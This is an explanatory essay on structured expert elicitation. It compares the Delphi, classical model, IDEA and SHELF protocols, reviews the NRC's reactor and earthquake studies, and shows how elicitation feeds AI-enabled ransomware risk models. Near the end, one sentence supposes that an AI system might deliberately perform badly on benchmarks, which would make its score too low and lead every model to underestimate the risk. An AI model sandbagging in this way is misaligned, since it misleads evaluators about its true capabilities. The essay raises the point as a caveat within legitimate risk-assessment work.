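# Structured expert elicitation and its use on AI questions

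## What structured expert elicitation is and how the main protocols differ

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure, fixed in advance, for obtaining probability judgments from several experts and combining them. Governments and companies use it when the data they want for a decision do not exist or will come too late. It has long been used in reactor safety, climate science and health, and researchers have recently tried it on the risks of AI. Some authors call it expert knowledge elicitation or structured expert judgment. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, complain that the field uses its terms inconsistently.

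In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a firm's files and demand money to release them. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much more damage these attacks will do to small firms once attackers have help from a capable AI system. They split the yearly damage into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the loss when it does. For attackers without useful AI help, they could draw on figures from police, security vendors and the press. They had no such figures for attackers with an AI system of a given strength, and nobody can give a system to real criminals and count the victims. They therefore asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between.

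Reactor safety has an older version of the same problem. The yearly chance that a reactor's core melts is so small that a few decades of operation reveal little about it, but regulators still have to decide whether to license the plant. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, note that NUREG-1150, an American risk study of five nuclear plants, took several hundred experts multiple years and covered hundreds of quantities. They also point out that any single outcome is compatible with a wide range of underlying probabilities. For example, one successful attack would not refute an expert who put the chance of success at 20% or one who put it at 60%.

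Expert judgment does not replace measurement, and Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, warns against treating it as a cheap alternative to research. On some subjects, experts may also know too little to narrow the range of plausible values at all. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, give the infection rate of a new virus as an example. The same concern applies fairly strongly to AI systems that nobody has built yet.

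### Degrees of belief, quantiles and calibration

The probability an expert gives for an event is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly that person expects the event given what they know. A casino can treat a probability as a long-run frequency because a roulette wheel spins thousands of times, but a new reactor design has no such record. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) traces the degree-of-belief interpretation to Frank Ramsey in 1926. Under this interpretation, two well-informed people can hold different probabilities for the same event without either being mistaken, so the choice of experts matters a good deal. Organisers insist on numbers because "likely" means different things to different readers, and *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) treats purely verbal answers as inadequate.

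A single best guess at a quantity, such as the number of attempts a ransomware gang makes in a year, doesn't show how unsure the expert is. Elicitors therefore usually ask for quantiles, which are values that the expert thinks the truth will fall below with a stated probability. Suppose an expert gives 10, 40 and 200 attempts as her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. She thinks there is a 5% chance of fewer than 10 attempts, a 50% chance of fewer than 40, and a 5% chance of more than 200. That leaves a 45% chance that the number is between 10 and 40, and a 45% chance that it is between 40 and 200. The upper range is much wider, so she thinks the true number could be much further above 40 than below it.

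An analyst can turn those three values into a full probability distribution. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, favour a shape that adds as little information as possible to what the expert gave. A bell curve or another standard form would add assumptions the expert may not share.

An expert is well calibrated when her stated probabilities match how often she turns out to be right. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an expert who is 70% sure of her interval on each of ten similar questions. If she is well calibrated, about seven of those intervals should contain the truth. Asking for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles allows a finer check. Over twenty questions, the truth should fall below the 5% quantile about once, above the 95% quantile about once, and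 in each of the two bands between them about nine times. A single question is not enough to judge calibration. Good calibration alone also doesn't make an expert useful, since a forecaster who gave the historical spread of outcomes every time could score well without telling the client anything new.

Most people do badly on this kind of check, usually because they are overconfident and give intervals that are too narrow. O'Hagan describes studies in which people gave intervals they were supposedly 95% sure of, and perhaps as few as 65% of those intervals contained the true value. At that rate, the true value falls outside the interval seven times as often as it should. This error matters especially when planning for disasters, because they tend to lie in the part of the range that the experts leave out.

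Some of the finding may be an artefact. Many studies used almanac questions, such as the lengths of rivers, and the researchers may have unconsciously picked ones with surprising answers. Experts in a real study also have motives that quiz volunteers do not: they may narrow a range to appear knowledgeable, or widen it if being wrong could have consequences for them. But O'Hagan also suspects that people simply cannot judge a 5% chance of being wrong. He asked participants on a training course to imagine driving a passenger to Heathrow airport. Some first gave a journey time that they were 95% confident of not exceeding, while others gave a time that they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. The average answer was about 90 minutes in both groups. This was one small sample, but it suggests that people asked for a 95% range give one that they vaguely consider "very likely" to contain the answer.

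### The stages of an elicitation

The protocols share most of their steps: define, recruit, brief, ask, discuss, ask again, combine, document. (The classical model leaves out the discussion of estimates and the second round.)

Organisers first write the target questions, which are the questions whose answers they want and do not know. They specify the place, period and units so that every expert reads each question the same way. Hemming and colleagues advise having at least two specialists, preferably from outside the panel, check the draft. Organisers then recruit a small panel. Hanea and colleagues say the current advice is four to ten people, although the IDEA guide aims for ten to twenty.

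The briefing covers the existing evidence and gives the experts practice in stating probabilities. The exercise can fail if the briefing is inadequate. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried to elicit probabilities remotely, it emailed the experts detailed written instructions. O'Hagan recounts that their answers showed they had either not read the instructions or not fully understood them.

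Each expert then answers alone and writes down the reasons for the estimate, called a rationale. All the established protocols require a private first answer, so that a senior or talkative colleague doesn't set everyone else's starting point. A facilitator, who runs the elicitation but gives no estimates, then shows the experts how their answers compare and asks why they differ. The experts then answer again.

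An example from Hemming and colleagues shows how much this second pass can matter. A panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on an Australian reef. All but one expert put it at 0.50 or lower, but the remaining estimate was so high that the group average was 10.16. After discussion, only three people changed their answers, and the average dropped to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. This is a single case in a guide that promotes the method, so it is weak evidence of how often discussion helps this much.

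Finally, the organisers combine the answers and write up the whole process so that an outsider can see how they reached the result. A remote IDEA elicitation takes two weeks to four months to prepare and up to six weeks to run. Lighter versions exist, but the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires even these to include a well-defined question, suitable experts, a review of the evidence and a record of the reasoning.

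### Combining two answers into one

Suppose two experts estimate the chance that an AI-assisted attack on a small firm succeeds. One says 20%, the other says 60%, and the decision maker wants a single number.

Mathematical aggregation uses a formula to combine the experts' estimates. The simplest formula is the plain average, which gives both experts equal weight and turns estimates of 20% and 60% into 40%. If earlier answers show the first expert to be the better judge, the analyst might give her three quarters of the weight: 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%. The experts never have to meet, and anyone can redo the calculation, but someone has to choose among many possible formulas. O'Hagan cites a 1985 result by the statistician Simon French showing that no fixed rule can satisfy two reasonable consistency conditions at once.

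In behavioural aggregation, the two experts agree on one judgment through discussion. They might discover that the first was picturing a firm with tested backups and the second a firm with none. Once they settle which firm the question is about, they might agree on 55%, or on 15%, which no weighted average of 20% and 60% could produce. The main reason to let experts talk is that a formula doesn't account for why they differ. But a junior expert may defer to a senior one, and a group that sets out to agree can end up surer than its evidence warrants, which psychologists call groupthink.

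O'Hagan likes to ask whose probability the combined number represents, a question that underlies the practical choice. Neither expert in the example believes 40%, and a negotiated 40% is hardly better if both still privately believe something else. In the Sheffield framework, which he helped develop, the experts agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing them. He reports that his panels have always reached such an answer.

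Hanea and Nane explain that in the classical model, devised by Roger Cooke, the experts instead agree beforehand on a method for combining their judgments, and none of them has to personally hold the resulting view. The choice between this approach and seeking consensus also affects the width of the final distribution. Soares and colleagues warn that seeking consensus can make the combined distribution artificially narrow, whereas averaging several experts' distributions leaves their disagreement visible as extra width.

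### The four protocols side by side

Delphi is the oldest of the four. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s. Its experts answer in rounds without meeting. The classical model dates from a 1991 book by Cooke and is distinguished by its seed questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts who do well on them get more weight on the target questions.

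The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions. It combines elements of Delphi and the classical model. The Sheffield framework, or SHELF, relies most heavily on the group and on the facilitator's skill.

| Protocol | Do the experts talk to each other? | Do the organisers score them? | Who produces the final number? |
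|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | No; they see anonymous summaries between rounds | No | The panel, if its answers converge, or the analyst, by averaging after a fixed number of rounds |
| Classical model | Not about their estimates | Yes, on seed questions | The analyst, by a formula with performance weights |
| IDEA | Yes, between two private rounds | Optional | The analyst, by a formula, often with equal weights |
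| SHELF | Yes, with a facilitator | No | The panel, by agreeing on an impartial observer's view |

In practice, the protocols vary and overlap more than the table shows. Soares and colleagues report that Delphi organisers have set the threshold for consensus anywhere from 51% to 80% agreement. Hanea and colleagues note that later descriptions of SHELF use an average when the panel cannot agree. Murray and colleagues followed the IDEA protocol in their ransomware study, which they call a modified Delphi.

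Nobody knows which of the four protocols gives the most accurate answers. A fair test would randomly assign many real experts to the protocols and ask them questions from their own fields whose answers later became known. O'Hagan says that people in the field have seen this as impractical, and Hanea and colleagues know of no comparison large enough to settle it. The closest evidence comes from studies of performance weights, which test the weights on held-out seed questions because the answers to the target questions rarely become known.

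For now, organisers choose a protocol by judging what is most likely to go wrong. If they worry that one panellist will dominate, they have reason to prefer collecting answers privately and combining them with a formula. The case for discussion is stronger when each expert knows a different part of the evidence.

### How an elicitation differs from a survey

In a one-off opinion survey, many people answer once without seeing anyone else's reasons. If the survey asks only for best guesses, the only available measure of uncertainty is the spread between respondents, which can be badly misleading. Ten specialists who have read the same report may all answer 30%, so the survey shows no spread, even though each of them might consider anything from 5% to 70% plausible. Hanea and colleagues recommend asking every expert for a distribution, which takes more effort from the experts but captures much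 more of what they believe.

The organisers of a bare survey also cannot tell when two respondents understood the question differently. Written rationales or a discussion can reveal this.

Soares and colleagues call an elicitation structured if the organisers prepare a protocol beforehand and then use it. Much of what is called elicitation would not meet this definition. They cite a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the British body that assesses whether treatments are worth their cost. Of these, 23 included expert elicitation in some form, but only four of the appraisals gave specific detail on the method.

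Surveys still have the advantage of reaching more people. A panel of eight cannot show how opinion divides across a whole profession, so a survey is a better way to find out what AI researchers in general believe.

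## Deciding how formal to be: reactor safety, earthquakes and agency standards

An expert elicitation can take a week of interviews with two specialists, or three years of workshops, fieldwork and outside review. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has decades of experience with the longer, more elaborate kind. Its most elaborate procedure, SSHAC, is named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which wrote it in the 1990s for earthquake studies. Many of the NRC's rules address problems found in earlier studies, so their history shows fairly well what the extra effort achieves.

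### Reactor accidents

The Rasmussen study of 1975 was the first probabilistic analysis of nuclear plant safety in the United States. About 60 staff and consultants worked on it for three years under Norman Rasmussen of MIT, according to the NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012). Experts in early studies of this kind took a starting event, such as a loss of power from outside the plant, and judged which failures would follow and how likely they were. The analysts put most of their effort into this framework and less into how they questioned the experts. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* notes that the Rasmussen study also lacked a comprehensive analysis of its uncertainty.

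The NRC took much more care over NUREG-1150, its study of five plants. The final version, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), describes seven panels of three to ten experts, so at most 70 experts in total. Lorenz and Fritz mention several hundred, which may include people outside the panels.

Staff reserved the panels for questions that were very uncertain, mattered a lot to the risk and had no widely accepted data, such as the pressure at which a containment building would fail. Project staff and laboratory specialists estimated many of the less important quantities themselves. For some important questions about core damage, the NRC also used its project staff as the panel.

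The panels drew experts from industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors. Specialists in decision analysis taught them about overconfidence and had them practise on almanac questions. The experts then heard presentations, often lasting several days, and received written suggestions for breaking each question into parts. They had one to four months to look for evidence and run their own calculations.

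At the final meeting the experts discussed their methods but not their numbers, because the organisers worried that people would unknowingly shift their estimates towards the group's. Two staff members, one trained in elicitation and one who knew the technical subject, then typically interviewed each expert in private. Each expert checked the write-up of their own judgments. The analysts weighted all the experts equally because many studies had found that this simple method performed best.

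*Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) presents the diverse panels, the training and the documentation as a response to earlier criticism. NUREG-1150 was also criticized. The NRC published a first draft in February 1987, then substantially changed both the analysis and the report after public comment and peer review. Two groups of reviewers were generally positive about the second draft, and the NRC published the final version in December 1990.

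Even then, the schedule left no time to analyse most of the uncertainty about what happens outside the plant, such as how a given radiation dose affects people, so the stated ranges for public harm are probably too narrow. The NRC also advises caution about any estimated risk at or below one in ten million per reactor per year, because events that the analysts did not study, and so did not ask the experts about, could matter more.

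### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

Regulators also need to know the seismic hazard at each plant, which is the yearly chance that the ground will shake harder than a given level. Earthquake records are too short to measure that chance directly for rare, violent shaking. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, each estimated the hazard for the central and eastern United States.

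Their studies had 56 sites in common. Livermore's average hazards were systematically higher for shaking with a yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the range that usually contributes most to reactor risk. The choice of study could change a plant's whole risk profile. In one example from NUREG-1150, the NRC used Livermore's figures and got an average core-damage frequency of 19 in 100,000 per year from earthquakes, compared with about 4 in 100,000 from accidents that begin with a failure inside the plant.

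Livermore's experts answered written questionnaires separately, did not meet in workshops and stayed anonymous. EPRI gave its experts a shared database, grouped them into teams of a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist, and held workshops on the data and the competing hypotheses. But EPRI's project staff handled ground motion themselves, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap between the results came from letting experts talk to each other.

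Government reviewers traced an important part of the gap to how experts had handled two linked numbers that describe how often earthquakes of different sizes occur. Another concern was that one of Livermore's five ground-motion experts gave estimates well outside the range of the other four.

One expert like this can greatly change an average. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of some level of shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The plain average is (4 × 0.00001 + 0.001) / 5 = 0.000208, or about 1 in 4,800, which is more than twenty times the estimate four of the five gave. The median, or middle answer, stays at 1 in 100,000 however high the fifth expert's number is. Neither result depends on whether the fifth expert has a good argument.

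Livermore later built a composite ground-motion model to deal with the outlier, but its results still differed from EPRI's. SSHAC began work in 1993, sponsored by the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI. Some of those involved wanted it to settle the difference between the two studies, but the committee decided that a better procedure would be more useful. The NRC published the committee's guidance in 1997.

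### How SSHAC separates advocates from judges

The committee dealt with outliers by separating the job of arguing for a view from the job of judging it. A proponent advocates a particular model and defends it against questions. A resource expert presents data impartially, including the data's limitations. Evaluators listen to both and compare the competing models with the evidence. The integrator, usually the same team as the evaluators, then builds a single model of the hazard. An extreme view counts in that model only if its proponent persuades the evaluators.

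People find it hard to stay in one role. At Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear-waste site in Nevada, the organisers of a 1990s earthquake study handed out hats labelled "evaluator" and "proponent". An evaluator may speak as a proponent for a session, provided everyone present knows. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) reports that people who switched roles this way were willing to reveal weaknesses in their own models, and that some proposed dropping those models.

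Evaluators express their judgment as a logic tree, a diagram that branches wherever more than one model or value is defensible. If they put a weight of 0.7 on one ground-motion model and 0.3 on another, the final distribution mixes the two models' results in that proportion. They aim to capture the "center, body, and range" of informed interpretations, meaning the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it, and its upper and lower limits.

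Under the 1997 guidance, evaluators had to represent the interpretations that the wider technical community would hold if all its members had seen the project's data and joined its discussions. Some readers took this to mean a poll of specialists, so in 2012 the NRC changed the wording to "technically defensible interpretations". Evaluators must now exclude any model they consider indefensible, rather than give it a token weight to look inclusive. This keeps bad models out of the average, but it also lets a small team remove an extreme possibility altogether, so reviewers need to closely examine the reasons for each exclusion.

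### The four study levels

| Level | Who makes the judgments? | How do they consult other experts? | How many reviewers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About two analysts | Little or not at all | About two |
| 2 | A small team | Individual calls, meetings or emails | Two or more |
| 3 | Usually two teams of five or more, one for earthquake sources and one for ground motion | Workshops | About four to seven |
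| 4 | Five to ten experts on each subject, or four to six small teams | Workshops | Four to seven |

All four levels require clear roles, full documentation and reviewers who follow the project while it is under way. If reviewers see only the finished work, they may find an omission that forces the team to start almost from scratch. In the NRC's view, many and perhaps most seismic hazard studies wouldn't qualify even for Level 1.

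Cost rises most between Levels 2 and 3, because Level 3 adds workshops and larger teams. Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in how they combine judgments. A Level 3 team debates the evidence and agrees on a single logic tree. At Level 4, each expert or small team builds its own tree in private meetings with a facilitator, who then combines the trees. The facilitator usually starts from equal weights but has to justify the final ones. The NRC has equal confidence in the two levels, and most nuclear projects now choose Level 3 because it is easier to run.

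The NRC suggests showing evaluators early results only relative to a base case. Evaluators need these results to see which inputs matter, but they may also know what level of shaking the plant can withstand. If they saw the actual hazard, they might adjust their model until the plant passed. This precaution would be useful well outside seismology.

The NRC acknowledges that no calculation can prove a study has captured the right range, and argues that such a test would make the study unnecessary. Confidence therefore has to come from the procedure and the reviewers' closing letter. That is fairly weak assurance, since a team can follow every step and still be overconfident. The NRC's argument also doesn't rule out testing the evaluators, whom organisers could score on seed questions as in the classical model.

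### What later studies showed

The Yucca Mountain volcanic hazard study is one of the few full studies to have been repeated. In 1996, a panel of ten experts finished estimating the chance that a volcano would disrupt the waste repository. About a decade later, after researchers had collected extensive new data, the Department of Energy commissioned a new analysis. The NRC reports that the centre, body and range of the two results were not significantly different. The agreement is encouraging, but six of the eight experts on the new panel had also served on the old one, and agreement doesn't show that either result was accurate.

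A Level 4 study of four Swiss nuclear sites, known as PEGASOS, was more controversial. Its average hazard estimates were higher than those from studies about 15 years earlier, and the sponsor blamed the procedure for an "unconstrained accumulation of uncertainties". The project's managers found that most of the increase came from mistakes in the older studies, including incorrect treatment of the natural variability in ground motion. The NRC considers the sponsor's complaint refuted, but it is not neutral because the method is its own.

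The Swiss study had faults. One panel had to estimate the properties of the ground under the plants, when spending more on site measurements would probably have worked better. Morgan warns against using elicitation in place of measurement in this way. The sponsors also didn't monitor the process closely, partly because the review panel reported to the regulator instead of to them. The NRC now wants sponsors to attend the workshops as observers.

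EPRI's 2004 ground-motion study was the first declared to be Level 3. A single integrator sought feedback from a panel of experts, who continued to act as proponents of their own models. Later Level 3 studies used larger teams and made all members jointly responsible for the result.

By 2012 the NRC no longer wanted people to call SSHAC "expert elicitation", because it thought the phrase suggested experts who arrive with their answers ready, whereas SSHAC evaluators share data, challenge each other and build models during the process. SSHAC still obtains and combines expert judgments by documented steps, so the difference is mostly one of emphasis. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the NRC asked operators to reassess their earthquake hazards, and every American nuclear plant is now covered by a Level 3 study.

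### What agencies ask for

Xing and Morrow set out the NRC's current general advice in *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024), which follows their 2016 white paper. They say expert judgment is needed when data are sparse or don't apply, uncertainty is great, or a problem is too complex to model accurately. A question about AI in 2040 could easily meet all of these conditions, yet experts might still know too little to help answer it.

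Agency documents also differ in standing. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued its advice as a white paper for public review and, according to *Review of SEE guidelines*, did not intend it as a final agency report. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) published full guidance in 2014. The NRC's SSHAC guidelines are not legally binding, and following them doesn't guarantee that the regulator will accept the result.

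The NRC requires a SSHAC team to list all the data, models and methods it considered, justify the ones it used and the ones it rejected, and give enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the calculation. EFSA's minimum documentation requirements for its lighter exercises are much less extensive.

The agencies disagree more about how to combine the experts' judgements. The NRC used equal weights in NUREG-1150 and still treats them as the usual starting point at SSHAC Level 4. EFSA's guidance covers the classical model, a version of Delphi and the Sheffield framework, so an organiser can weight experts by their scores or ask them to agree on one distribution. Researchers still dispute whether performance weights improve the result, which may be a good reason for an agency not to impose a single method.

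Level 3 falls somewhere between averaging and consensus. The team has to settle on one logic tree, but its members only have to agree on how much support each model has, not on which model is correct. Their role resembles that of the rational impartial observer in the Sheffield framework.

AI rules are less specific about method. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model systemic risks. It defines risk modelling as laying out the steps that lead to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Those estimates can be qualitative, so a developer could model a risk without convening an expert panel.

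Touzet and colleagues also found that published attempts to estimate AI risk mostly measure what models can do and do not estimate the probability of harm. They recommend structured elicitation with calibration, and describe a system in which regulators compare developers' results with risk limits set in advance. Two of them, Murray and Quarks, also worked on the ransomware study, so they are promoting a method they use themselves.

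### Choosing a level

The NRC compares the costs of the SSHAC levels only in relative terms, but past projects give some idea of the time involved. The original Yucca Mountain volcano study took about two and a half years, and the repeat took more than three. The Department of Energy then ran five narrower elicitations for the repository in about a year each by using panels of four or five people, a contracted schedule and fewer questions. EPRI's 2004 study also took a year, but it covered only ground motion. A remote IDEA exercise takes up to five and a half months, according to Hemming and colleagues.

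Before recruiting anyone, an organiser should check whether the money would be better spent on measuring the quantity. If measurement isn't possible, two analysts can make a rough estimate and see whether any plausible answer would change the decision. The rule of thumb below is for questions that pass both checks. The times for the two lightest options are rough guesses, and the others are based on the projects above.

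| Situation | Reasonable procedure | People | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are cheap to reverse, or specialists largely agree | Analysts review the evidence and reviewers check their work, as in SSHAC Level 1 | About 4 | 2 to 6 weeks |
| Mistakes are costly, but specialists disagree only on details | A small team also interviews outside experts and tests which inputs matter, as in Level 2 | About 6, plus interviewees | 1 to 3 months |
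| Mistakes are costly and specialists disagree widely | A panel answers privately, discusses and answers again, as in IDEA | 10 to 20 experts, plus staff | 1 to 6 months |
| Mistakes could be catastrophic, the science is contested and a regulator has to accept the result | Teams of evaluators hold workshops under continuous review, as in Level 3 | 15 or more, plus invited specialists | 1 to 3 years |

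An organiser who can't afford the right procedure should usually cut the number of questions first. A project can also use different procedures for different questions, as NUREG-1150 did. The NRC has a lighter option for routine work. *Simplified Expert Elicitation Procedure for Risk Assessment of Operating Events* describes a short method for judging incidents at working plants, where staff had previously consulted experts informally.

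With AI, time may be a tighter limit than money. Developers often replace their leading models within months, so a two-year study of one model's risks would probably finish after most users had moved on to its successor. A panel that reports within a few months suits such questions better. The longer procedure makes more sense for quantities that change slowly, such as how much a small firm loses in a ransomware attack.

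## Breaking a risk into quantities and asking how they depend on each other

Organisers have to turn a broad worry, such as AI making ransomware worse, into questions with numerical answers. "How many ransomware attacks will there be?" is too vague. Experts need to know the place, period, units and population, and any conditions they should assume. A better question is "How many firms in the European Union with fewer than 250 employees will pay a ransom to recover encrypted files between 1 January and 31 December 2027, assuming that no member state bans such payments?"

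Organisers can check a draft question by imagining an observer who knows every fact about the past and future. If the observer would have to ask what the question meant before answering, the question needs more work. Decision analysts call this the clairvoyance test. The ransom question nearly passes, but the observer might still ask whether part-time staff count as employees.

Ambiguous units cause problems even in careful studies. A criminal who steals passwords may run a few email campaigns a year, each reaching thousands of people. If one expert counts campaigns as attempts and another counts emails, their answers could differ a thousandfold even if they agree about everything else. Murray and colleagues addressed this by assuming that preparing a campaign always succeeds and estimating the chance of success against each target.

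Conditions can be harder to pin down, especially for AI systems that don't exist yet. SaferAI, where Murray and several co-authors work, describes an AI system by the hardest task it can solve on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) specifies that the system solves this task more than nine times out of ten, solves all easier tasks and mostly fails at harder ones. The definition is precise, but real systems sometimes solve a hard task and fail an easier one, so the observer might reply that no system fits the description.

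It also helps to ask for quantities in the form experts normally use. Hanea and Nane warn that the task becomes much harder when experts are asked for the inverse of the quantity their field uses. They also show how quantiles can fail for small counts. Suppose an expert's median for the number of diseased reefs among ten is one. If her 5% quantile must be a lower whole number, it can only be zero, which implies a 5% chance of a negative number of reefs. Asking for the probability of each possible count would avoid this.

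Some models require numbers that nobody can observe. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reports that experts in nuclear accident studies refused to estimate certain coefficients directly. Analysts can instead ask experts how wide a radioactive plume would be at several distances downwind, then work backwards to the coefficients that would produce those widths.

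### Splitting the risk into parts

SaferAI's cyber models, published in December 2025, all multiply the four quantities from the ransomware study:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is 100 × 50 × 0.02 × $200,000 = $20 million. Suppose AI then brings in 20% more gangs, lets each gang make 50% more attempts, raises the success rate to 3% and increases the damage per success by 10%. The expected damage almost triples to $59.4 million, although no single quantity rises by more than 50%. Errors multiply too, so an expert who overestimates all four quantities by 50% overestimates the total about fivefold.

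SaferAI splits the probability of success further into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 aims that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. The modellers include an aim as a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. They leave out steps whose failures another step already covers, to avoid counting the same failure twice.

If an attacker needs every step to succeed, the model multiplies the steps' probabilities. If either of two methods would be enough and the attacker can try both, the model calculates the chance that at least one succeeds. If the methods have independent chances of 30% and 20%, the combined chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. The models leave out routes to success that the modellers didn't think of, which lowers the estimates.

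Smaller questions are easier to think about, and the answers show which step is holding attackers back. Murray and colleagues also describe the drawbacks of splitting a question too far. An expert estimating how likely a government's hackers are to get into a network can draw on everything she knows about such break-ins, while a model that lists particular methods will miss some. Experts may also picture different methods when they answer the narrow questions, so their combined answers may not describe any possible attack.

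The workload also grows quickly. The small-firm ransomware model has ten quantities, and each expert had to consider five levels of AI ability, which makes 50 sets of estimates. SaferAI reduced the workload by not asking about any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time without AI.

Decomposition works less well for attacks that nobody attempts today. If no amateur hackers currently target uranium plants, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it cannot give a useful estimate. Experts then have to estimate the number of attackers from scratch.

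### When one step depends on another

Werner and colleagues treat two quantities as independent for an expert if learning one would not change her beliefs about the other. Independence is therefore also a judgment, and two experts can reasonably disagree about it.

How the quantities depend on each other can matter more than the individual estimates. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time. If one common cause decides all three, such as whether the target firm has installed a particular security update, it succeeds 50% of the time.

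Most cases probably fall between these extremes. Imagine that half of all firms have weak defences, and that attackers have a 90% chance of succeeding at each step against these firms but only 10% against the rest. Averaged across all firms, each step still has a 50% chance of success, but the chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%. Organisers who can identify the common cause can ask about the two kinds of firm separately, so experts don't have to estimate a correlation.

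Otherwise, they can ask for each step's probability given that the earlier steps succeeded. For an attack with steps s₁ to sₙ:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". In the example, the answers are 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89, and their product is again 36.5%. The later probabilities are higher because an attacker who has got through the first step is probably inside a weakly defended firm.

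SaferAI uses a shorter version. Its experts estimate P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B), the chance of each step given only the previous step and the AI system's benchmark score, B. This shortcut is exact if "the previous step succeeded" means that the attack has got through every step so far, and organisers should say so in the question. Murray and colleagues justify the shortcut by pointing out that an attack fails if any step fails, but that isn't quite enough. If an attacker could succeed at step 2 after failing at step 1, the probability of step 3 given only step 2 would also be 0.82, and the product would fall to 33.6%.

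Including the benchmark score accounts for one common cause, the strength of the AI system, but attackers' skill and firms' defences still vary. The modellers list several other limits:

- Each step either succeeds or fails, so a break-in that leaves traces counts the same as a clean one.
- An attacker may repeat a step several times, and experts have to combine all the repetitions in their heads.
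- Defenders do not respond to the attackers' use of AI.
- The number of attackers does not rise when attacks become more likely to succeed.

The last of these could lower the estimate. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, one with 100 attackers and a 1% success rate, the other with 300 attackers and a 3% success rate. If each attacker makes 100 attempts, there are 100 successes in the first future and 900 in the second, an average of 500. Multiplying the averages instead gives 200 × 100 × 0.02 = 400.

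All the models also share a possible source of error. If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full ability, or the system deliberately performs badly, its benchmark score will be too low and every model will underestimate the risk.

### Keeping each expert's answers together

Organisers can also lose the dependence between steps when they combine experts' estimates. Suppose one expert gives 0.2 for each of two steps and another gives 0.8 for each. Averaging the experts' estimates for each step first gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the attack. Multiplying each expert's estimates first gives 0.04 and 0.64, which average to 0.34.

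The second calculation, which multiplies first, is the right one for averaging the experts' views of the whole attack. An expert who thinks defences are poor tends to give high answers at every step, and averaging step by step discards that pattern. The gap between the two results grows with the number of steps. With ten steps and the same answers, averaging first gives about 0.1%, while multiplying first gives about 5.4%.

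SaferAI's software therefore picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, calculates the damage, and repeats the process many times. This preserves the differences between experts, but it misses links between one expert's uncertainties about different quantities, because the software draws each value independently. If an expert is unsure how good defences are in general, her errors on several steps will probably go in the same direction, so the range of results will be too narrow.

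### Asking experts about dependence

When no common cause is easy to name, organisers can ask experts directly how two quantities are related. The table shows five ways to ask how the yearly number of attacks relates to the average damage per attack.

| What the expert gives | Example question | Answer if the two are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional quantiles | If there are 10,000 attacks, what are your 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for damage per attack? | The same quantiles as without this information |
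| Conditional probability | If the number of attacks is above your median, what is the chance that damage per attack is too? | 50% |
| Probability of both being high | What is the chance that both are above your medians? | 25% |
| Rank correlation | From −1 to 1, how closely does the ordering of years by attacks match their ordering by damage per attack? | 0 |
| Probability of concordance | Of two years picked at random, what is the chance that the one with more attacks also has more damage per attack? | 50% |

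Ramousse, Mendoza Lugo and colleagues (2024), in *Elicitation of Rank Correlations with Probabilities of Concordance*, applied the last method to building management.

Analysts usually have to convert the expert's answer into the number their model uses. To do this, they assume a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into one without changing any of them. With the common normal copula, a conditional probability p corresponds to a correlation r through p = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so an answer of 70% gives an ordinary correlation of about 0.59. Another copula would give a different figure for the same answer.

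Experts can also contradict themselves. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. An expert who estimates each pair separately may give 0.3 for A and C. Analysts can adjust her numbers until they are consistent, but she may not agree with the result.

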